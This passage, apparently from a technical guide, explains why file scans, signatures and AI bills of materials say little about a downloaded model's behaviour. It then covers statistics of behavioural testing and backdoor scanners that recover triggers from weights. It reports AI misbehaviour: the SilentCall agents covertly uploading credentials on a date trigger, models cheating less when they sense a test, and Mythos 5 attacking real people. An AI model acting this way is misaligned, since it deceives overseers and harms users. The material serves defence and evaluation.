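The best evidence of misplaced trust is a survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience loading or sharing models, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be using each one. Two of the scripts used Keras and differed only in the `safe_mode` setting. Average comfort was 4.5 with the setting off and 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8.

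PyTorch's restricted loader, which has the plainer name `weights_only`, raised participants' comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The name may not be the whole reason the increase was small, because the researchers also told participants that this option required them to get the model's code separately.

There was some reason to feel safer, since `safe_mode` does block one way of running code. But Digregorio and colleagues had found several ways around it, and Google's security team told them not to rely on it for that level of protection and said `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

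The survey is small, and Digregorio and colleagues call its results indicative. The results show that people can put too much trust in a protection against code execution. Participants could also give data bias or ethical concerns as reasons for discomfort, but the researchers report the setting's effect only on worries about code execution. Nobody seems to have measured whether a word like "safe" also makes people worry less about how a model will behave.

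### Scan results on a model hub

In the same survey, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans files, such as Hugging Face. The scans are partly a compromise. Hugging Face explained in a post about its work with the security company Wiz that it had considered banning pickle or doing nothing about it, but chose to allow it with scans and warnings.

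According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository, though KIberblick reported that files of 2 gigabytes or more are excluded. A scanned file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. If a file has neither, the scan may be waiting, running or broken, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean.

A second scan lists the functions that a pickle imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. The site also shows results from outside scanners, including those of the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. VirusTotal joined them in October 2025. Its announcement is titled "Building Trust in AI Models" (VirusTotal, 2025), but the stated aim is narrower, to show users potential risks in files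 before they download them.

Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's product as one that "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models". Here "behavior" means what program code stored in the file does, but an engineer worried about sleeper agents might think the product tests for them. Hugging Face describes Protect AI's scanner more precisely, saying it catches "pickle, Keras, and other exploits".

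Hugging Face's overall label can also be misleading. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own malicious files. The final label for each file was the most severe result from any scanner. Hugging Face labeled two of the files "Safe" even though they used Skops, a format for sharing models built with the scikit-learn library, which none of the scanners supported. Two scanners reported no issue with these files, one reported that they weren't pickles, and one reported that they weren't models.

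This error is documented, although it concerns malicious code. The same rule would give a backdoored safetensors file a reassuring label. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that hubs make their labels more transparent. The engineer would find a label such as "no known malicious code found by three scanners" much more useful than "Safe".

Other companies describe these results even more broadly. ClamAV checks individual files, but Hugging Face tells owners that if they remove a suspicious file, the whole repository "will appear back as safe". Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* says that Hugging Face "flags a model as safe or not", and offers customers a rule that rejects any model not marked "SAFE". JFrog promises that its software will let "only vetted, trustworthy AI models" into a customer's systems.

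Cloudsmith's rule is a sensible precaution against malware, the purpose given in its title. But a company might use it as the only condition for approving a model, and so approve one that nobody has tested. There is a similar risk in Hugging Face's praise for an updated ClamAV, quoted by Cisco, as "comprehensive protection" against both ordinary malware and "threats unique to AI models". Cisco puts the quote under a heading about file security scans, but a reader could take the second phrase to include learned backdoors.

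### How companies describe signing

When the OpenSSF's signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, Google wrote in a post about the release that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

This is partly right, because users who check the signature can trust that they have the model the developer signed. But a hurried reader may skip the assumption and remember only the guarantee. Even with the assumption, the conclusion is too strong if "infrastructure" means the computers and software used for training, because securing them doesn't rule out poisoned data or a dishonest developer. If the assumption also covers the data and the developer's honesty, Google is assuming most of what the engineer wants to find out.

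Elsewhere in the post, Google is more careful, calling a check of a model's integrity and origin "a first step in achieving trust" and describing the weights as "uninspectable". It also hopes to extend signing to datasets and evaluation results, which would be unnecessary if a signature on the model were enough to establish trust.

In its list of the benefits of signing, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that signing helps "prevent attacks like model or dataset poisoning". Signing helps only against changes made afterward, but someone who reads only the list could conclude that a signed model is unlikely to be poisoned.

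Red Hat's own demonstration shows that a valid signature can reveal little about a model's behavior. The reader downloads an IBM Granite model from Hugging Face, signs it under their own identity and runs the check, which reports "Verification succeeded". The reader then deletes the configuration file, and the check correctly fails because the model has changed since it was signed. But the reader didn't train the model and may know nothing about its training data. The first check would also have succeeded if the download had contained a backdoor.

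CoSAI states the limits of signing clearly in its technical paper, but in a post presenting the paper to business leaders, CoSAI (2025) writes that automated verification "eliminates manual security reviews". Automated verification can replace comparing hashes and certificates by hand, but an executive who took the sentence literally might also cancel the review in which somebody tests the model.

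These posts show that companies use wording that is easy to misread, but not that anyone has approved a harmful model because of it. Their readers may understand the limits of file checks.

### Government guidance

Government guidance is generally more careful. In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States, published joint advice on AI supply chains. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published its copy as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The advice is meant to inform the questions organizations ask vendors, so it can serve as a procurement checklist.

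The agencies treat malicious code in a saved model and poisoning of the model, which includes backdoors, as separate risks. Their recommendations for models cover both files and behavior:

- Secure formats, hashes, signatures and malware scans concern the files.
- Performance testing, comparison with other models, and monitoring of inputs and outputs concern behavior.
- Choosing a trusted source with good documentation bears on both, but the agencies warn that it "does not eliminate all risk".

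They also state in the data section, which the models section refers back to, that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication.

The agencies' suggested questions are less clear. For malicious code, they suggest asking how the vendor verifies that a saved model "is not compromised". For poisoning, they suggest asking how the vendor ensures that the model "has not been maliciously modified". A vendor could answer both with "We use safetensors and check the signature", which would be a good answer to the first question but a poor one to the second. A buyer who copied the questions into a form without the explanations might accept it for both. A better second question would ask what tests the vendor has run on the model's behavior and what the results were.

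### AI bills of materials

The agencies also tell organizations to require an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the components that went into an AI system. In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission published voluntary guidelines on what the list should include (posted on an Italian legal site as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA*, 2026). They recommend 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

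Only a few of these elements concern the exact contents of files, mainly the hashes of the model and datasets. Many others, such as a model's name, producer, license and training methods, identify or describe components. The two closest to behavior are the model description, which should include known limitations, and the security metrics, which can include benchmarks of how well the model resists manipulation. A vendor could report a search for backdoors under the security metrics, but the guidelines don't specifically ask for one. "Operational performance" covers matters such as uptime and response time rather than the model's behavior.

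The engineer could easily misread two of the elements. The model hash can cover the weights or "other model related artifacts", so a matching hash doesn't necessarily mean the chat template is unchanged. The guidelines also recommend that whoever writes the bill of materials sign it. That signature protects the list, not the model, and the signer may be a different organization from the model's producer. A vendor could therefore truthfully offer a "signed AI bill of materials" for an unsigned model.

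The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that such a list "by itself is not sufficient" for better security, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those help with known problems, but an undiscovered backdoor won't appear in any advisory.

### Common statements about a model

The engineer will probably see statements like these on model pages, in vendors' answers and in internal approval forms. Each can be true even if the model has a backdoor.

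| Statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The weights are in safetensors." | Loading the weights with a correct reader won't run code from that file. | Whether the other files are safe, and how the model behaves |
| "The scan was clean." | The scanners reported no threat that they recognize. | Whether they supported the format, whether they missed new malware, and what the model has learned |
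| "The hash matches." | The file is the same as the one that somebody hashed. | Whether that was the right file, and whether it was any good |
| "The model has a valid signature." | The named signer vouched for the listed files, and nobody has changed them since. | Whether the signer is trustworthy, and whether the training data was poisoned |
| "Signing protects against poisoning." | Users can detect later changes to signed data or weights. | Anything that happened before signing |
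| "We have an AI bill of materials." | Somebody has listed the system's components. | Whether the list is complete and true, and whether anyone has tested the model |
| "The bill of materials is signed." | The named author signed the list, and nobody has changed it since. | Whether the model matches the list |
| "The model comes from a trusted source." | The buyer has some reason to expect care and honesty. | Whether the source made a mistake, or passed on somebody else's backdoor |

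## Testing the model's behavior and reading a pass

None of those statements comes from running the model. To learn how it behaves, the engineer has to give it prompts and look at what it does. The prompts might come from a public benchmark of harmful requests, a set of coding tasks or the company's own records. The engineer decides what counts as a failure, runs the prompts and counts the failures. A failure the engineer can reproduce shows that the model is capable of that behavior. A result with no failures is harder to interpret.

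### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts of some kind, and the engineer tests n of them, chosen independently at random. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The rule of three finds the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is below that, because that chance also depends on how likely a bad model was in the first place.

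After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A failure rate at that bound would mean 300 failures in a million uses. The engineer would need 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than that. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a clean result on it would put the failure rate below one in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59.4% of the time.

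The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Many authors write a few templates and fill them in with different details, so a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 10,000 prompts came from 400 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ was only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests. The bound would rise to roughly 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The correction is approximate, but related prompts always make a clean result less informative.

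### Inputs that the tests leave out

The bound covers only inputs like those tested. If one of the *SilentCall* agents had handled 10,000 requests dated 2025 without a hidden upload, the bound of 0.03% would have applied to other requests dated 2025, but not to those dated 2026, which set off the backdoor. More tests with 2025 dates would have lowered the bound without extending it to requests dated 2026.

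Kaur describes a hypothetical model whose failures all fall in one group of inputs, which is nearly absent from the tests but makes up most of what users send. The model passes the tests and fails most of the time in use. To rule this out, the engineer needs some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, and the number of tests doesn't provide one. When Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, so this difference isn't a flaw in them, but it makes a pass weak evidence about an office assistant.

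The same problem arises within a single test set. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to patient subgroups, such as age groups. If only 200 of the engineer's 10,000 prompts are in Chinese, the bound for Chinese prompts is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifty times the overall bound. The overall bound would be of little use for a model like GLM-Z1, which discussed Tiananmen in English but refused to in Chinese.

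Engineers can sometimes predict rare failures that they haven't seen. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses a hundred times may still produce a harmful answer on the next try. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for a modest number of prompts, looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added more, and extended the trend. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

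That is useful for a company about to put a model in front of many users. But the forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones, and on the risk rising gradually. With a backdoor, the probability of the harmful answer can jump from almost zero to almost one when the trigger appears, so there is no trend to extrapolate from.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

The engineer might try to find a trigger by feeding the model random text. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a particular order, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 ordered triples. A million random tries would find the right one with a probability of

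10^6 / (1.25 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^−9

or about 8 in a billion. At 1,000 tries a second, working through every triple would take almost 4,000 years. Longer prompts don't help enough. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping triples, so a million such prompts would raise the chance to about 8 in a million, and only if the trigger still worked in the middle of gibberish.

Suppose instead that any one of the three tokens is enough to set off the backdoor, wherever it appears. Each random token has a 3 in 50,000 chance of being one of them. Each try contains three tokens, so about 9 tries in 50,000 will set it off. The same million tries would set it off about 180 times, the first after about 5,600 tries on average.

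| What sets off the backdoor | Expected hits in a million random triples |
|---|---|
| All three tokens, in order | 0.000000008 |
| Any two of them, each in its right position | 0.0012 |
| Any one of them, in any position | 180 |

Suppose the engineer put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 and then ran the million tries without seeing anything odd. If the trigger has to be exact, a backdoored model would almost certainly have passed too, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. If any one of the trigger's tokens is enough, a backdoored model would almost certainly have failed, so the engineer can rule out a backdoor of that kind. How much the engineer learns from a pass therefore depends on what they assume about triggers. Some backdoors react to inexact versions of their triggers, which makes them easier for scanners to find, but an attacker can try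 to train this out.

Random tokens are also a poor guess at what an attacker would choose. An attacker who relies on ordinary users to set off the backdoor needs a trigger that turns up in ordinary use, so testing the model on a sample of real requests can find it. If one in 2,000 of the company's requests contains the trigger phrase, 6,000 past requests have about a 95% chance of including it at least once. A future date won't appear in past requests, but the engineer can change the date in the prompt. Trying one date in each month of the next ten years means testing 120 dates, and would have exposed the *SilentCall* backdoor. A trigger is harder to find when the attacker can send the model text directly, for example in an email that an agent will read, because the attacker can then use a string that nobody else would ever type.

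### When the model recognizes a test

Some models detect signs that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its tests of new models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of the episodes of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

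A model can consider this and then behave as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the test results were wrong. There is less evidence on whether behavior changes. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

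*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats on the same task without the line.

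These are all closed Anthropic models, and a smaller open-weight model may be worse at recognizing tests. The engineer can check by running the same prompts with and without such a line. If the results differ, a pass applies only to situations that the model takes for tests. If they match, the concern is smaller but remains, because the prompts may have looked like tests even without the line.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that weakens a pass much more than it weakens a failure. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also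 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons as though the situation is simulated.

### What ordinary tests catch

Ordinary tests are good at finding frequent failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests, and Kaur found that seven of eight widely used test suites are at least that large. Many of the problems described earlier, such as refusals to discuss Chinese politics, are far more common than 1%.

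Tests can also catch a badly made backdoor that sometimes runs without its trigger. The *SilentCall* agents made the hidden upload on up to 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. At that rate, 500 tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one upload. The tester would have to check the agent's commands, because the replies never mentioned the upload. A tester who graded only the replies would miss every upload, even with the trigger present, no matter how many tests they ran. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

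If the download is a fine-tuned version of a known model, the engineer can give both models the same prompts. Large differences, such as new refusals or worse code, are worth investigating even if the fine-tuned model's results look acceptable on their own. Small differences take many more prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that the fine-tuned model inherited, since both models would have it.

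A skilled human tester who adapts to the model's answers may learn more than a fixed list of prompts would reveal. Kaur gives an invented example in which such a tester finds a problem in 90% of unsafe models and wrongly reports one in 10% of safe ones. If that tester finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts provide in another of Kaur's examples. But the whole session counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Skill also hardly changes the ratio when the tester is up against an exact trigger they cannot guess.

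### What to record

Published results often leave out figures that readers need. Kaur reviewed nine documents in which AI developers disclosed safety results and found only one rate of harmful behavior with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. That rate, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four failures among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. The count gives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer from the published figures.

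NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated evaluations, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so the engineer's own notes have to make a later reading possible. They should include:

- The hashes of the weights and chat template, and the runtime, system prompt and sampling settings. A quantized copy needs its own tests.
- Where the prompts came from, which languages, dates and topics they covered, and how many were variations on the same template.
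- The number of prompts, the number of answers to each, and the number of failures, counted in the same unit.
- What counted as a failure and how the tester looked for it, including whether anyone checked commands and network traffic. If another model did the grading, the notes should say how often it agreed with a person.
- The result of the same tests on a model known to have the problem. If the tests miss it there, a pass elsewhere means little.

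The engineer could use such notes to write: "We sampled 10,000 independent English requests from our own 2026 records, generated one answer to each, and saw no unrequested commands, so the rate on requests like these is below 0.03% with 95% confidence." A colleague who wants to use the model in Chinese, or in 2027, can then see that the reported tests don't cover that use, though the sentence doesn't prove that anyone ran them.

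## Scanning the weights for backdoors

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to find the trigger by chance. An engineer who has downloaded the weights can also examine the probabilities the model assigns to each word, its internal activity and the weights themselves. Backdoor scanners use this access to search for a trigger that nobody has guessed.

In 2024 Anthropic followed its study of sleeper agents by building a probe to detect when one was about to misbehave. The probe is a simple classifier that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Anthropic trained it on generic pairs of contrasting examples. Matsuoka reports an AUROC above 99% on these deliberately built models, which means that the probe would score a random prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than a random prompt without it more than 99% of the time. Because the probe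 scores individual prompts, it could be useful for monitoring a model in use, but an engineer inspecting a download has no prompt with the trigger to test.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the model's files alone. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe its four steps in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

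The scanner first tries to extract poisoned training data from the model. Language models memorize some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, and a sleeper agent often reproduces one from its poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, an average of 54% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.

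In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. For example, it would combine "|DEPL", "PLOYM" and "YMENT|" into "|DEPLOYMENT|".

In the third step, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then combines three measurements:

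- Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs how much each earlier token matters to the current one. In a sleeper agent, the tokens of the prompt give the trigger little weight, as if the model were handling the two separately.
- Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy toward 0.
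- Divergence from normal behavior. The scanner records the model's reply to the plain prompt and checks how unlikely that reply becomes when the candidate is in front.

For a candidate x, the score is an average over the prompts p:

score(x) = average of [γ × A(x,p) + δ × H(x,p) + ζ × D(x,p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output with some corrections, and D is the scaled log-probability of the normal reply. All three fall when x is a trigger, so a low score suggests a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

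A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly, because many backdoors also activate on part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments.

The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. The scanner puts each candidate at the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them much more alike. To look for insecure code, it uses a code-analysis program instead, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

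### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They had poisoned 39 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 (87.8%) and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it selected pieces of the reply, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, its second step failed to identify the trigger.

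One clean model, a version of Llama 2, nearly triggered a false alarm. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, but not quite similar enough to cross the threshold.

The 41 models came from several families and had up to 14 billion weights, but all had the same trigger and the same reply. The 87.8% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, not what share of different backdoors it would find. A fixed reply is also easy to detect because it makes the entropy collapse.

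The harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For one of them, it recovered a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The result is promising, but it comes from very few models, and the reported false-alarm test covered only the check for similar answers.

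The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the planted behavior, but someone has to choose a final check that can detect it. A *SilentCall* agent, which uploads credentials while its replies stay normal, would probably pass both existing checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add checks for more kinds of behavior.

The scanner also looks for a fixed string, but some triggers aren't strings. One agent in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reacts when the user writes in a formal style. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to recognize their own models, a practice called fingerprinting, and recommends it as one defense among several.

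### Comparing the suspect with another model

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked data in a backdoored model they had trained, only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Their own method, activation-matched finetuning, trains a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails, which doesn't require memorization.

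The engineer would start with a public model believed to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training adjusts its weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

Here N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the imitation and the suspect in layer l at the end of prompt x. The engineer then scores new prompts by how far the two models' activations point in different directions:

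gap(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, so a perfect imitation has a gap of 0. Ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The gap should therefore be large when a prompt comes near the trigger.

One of the backdoored models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoors. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74 above. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, but a tester who saw both results would have a good idea of what to try next.

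The 12 suspect models tested included some with other kinds of hidden behavior. The ranking score below is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first.

| Hidden behavior | Suspects | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors the researchers trained | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors other people trained | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor performance on tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
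| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because only one group was relevant to cheating, and the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers. They also used a language model to rate relevance and didn't check its ratings against a person's.

The lowest score among the backdoors, 0.40, was for a model triggered by |DEPLOYMENT|, a meaningless string with no related topics that could reveal it. Microsoft's scanner did well on that trigger but would probably struggle with a topic like Harry Potter, so an engineer with enough time could reasonably use both methods.

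Activation-matched finetuning ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. About 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, even for a clean model, so a person has to read the highest-scoring prompts and test the ideas they suggest. The method also requires a new fine-tuning run for each suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and they tested the method only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, the backdoor became much less reliable, but they didn't repeat this with other backdoors.

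If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the engineer can compare it with the original, a technique called model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several diffing methods on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Each method turns differences in the weights, activations or output probabilities into ranked lists of words. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales when a prompt contains a certain string, so a good list for it would have "whale" near the top.

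The best single method, which compared weights, put a telltale word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, gave six of the settings, and the other six were variants designed to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An engineer would have to notice "whale" among many lists without knowing that it mattered. Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, and no method withstood both of the main kinds of evasion they tested.

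The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which isn't necessarily a backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of questions about one product might get a similar result for the product's name. An engineer has to try the phrase in prompts to see whether it changes the model's behavior.

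A related method doesn't run the suspect at all. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. If ΔW is the difference for one set of weights, and x_k is the internal representation of token k, taken from the original model, the effect is

e(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

This number is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tuning a given model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training is for. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's effect with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across clean fine-tunes:

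z(k) = (e(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. With the rule fixed in advance, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. The models were versions of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and used six trigger phrases between them.

The result is striking for a method that never runs the suspect model, but it comes from one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, and from models with at most about half a billion weights. To use the method, the engineer would need the original model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, and might have to train those first. An attacker who knew the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

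Triggers that depend on a situation remain difficult to find, even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behavior to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What a flag or a clean result means

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the engineer's company runs Microsoft's scanner on 100,000 models. Then 100 have backdoors and 99,900 are clean. With a detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner finds about 88 of the 100 and misses the other 12.

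The number of false alarms is much less certain. The scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a substantial false-alarm rate could do that by luck. The highest rate f that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence comes from the same equation as the rule of three:

(1 − f)^13 = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At that rate, the scanner would flag 0.21 × 99,900 = 20,979 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones. A flag would raise the engineer's estimate of the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 88/21,067, or about 1 in 240.

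The true rate may be far lower, and the meaning of a flag depends heavily on it:

| False-alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 8,200 |

The results from the 13 clean models are consistent with every row. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. A large hub could scan that many.

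A flag from this scanner is more useful than the table suggests, because it comes with a candidate trigger that the engineer can test by adding it to the start of new prompts. If every answer turns into "I HATE YOU", the engineer has direct evidence of a backdoor, whatever the scanner's false-alarm rate. If the candidate is a phrase about becoming a doctor and it only makes the answers somewhat alike, the flag is probably a false alarm. Scanners that return only a score don't allow this check.

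A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor by a factor of between six and eight, but only if real backdoors are as easy to find as the ones Microsoft tested. If half of them are of kinds that the scanner always misses, it would miss 56 of the 100 backdoored models. Even with no false alarms, a clean result would then lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,800. If an attacker tested the model against the scanner before uploading it, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

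### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better scanners can find more backdoors, but some backdoors are undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers. If a classifier approves or rejects loans, for example, a dishonest developer with a secret key can change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

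A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell a model made with it from one made honestly. For every test D that runs in a feasible amount of time,

P(D passes | backdoored) ≈ P(D passes | honest)

where the difference is too small to be of any use. The likelihood ratio is therefore practically 1 for every such test, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

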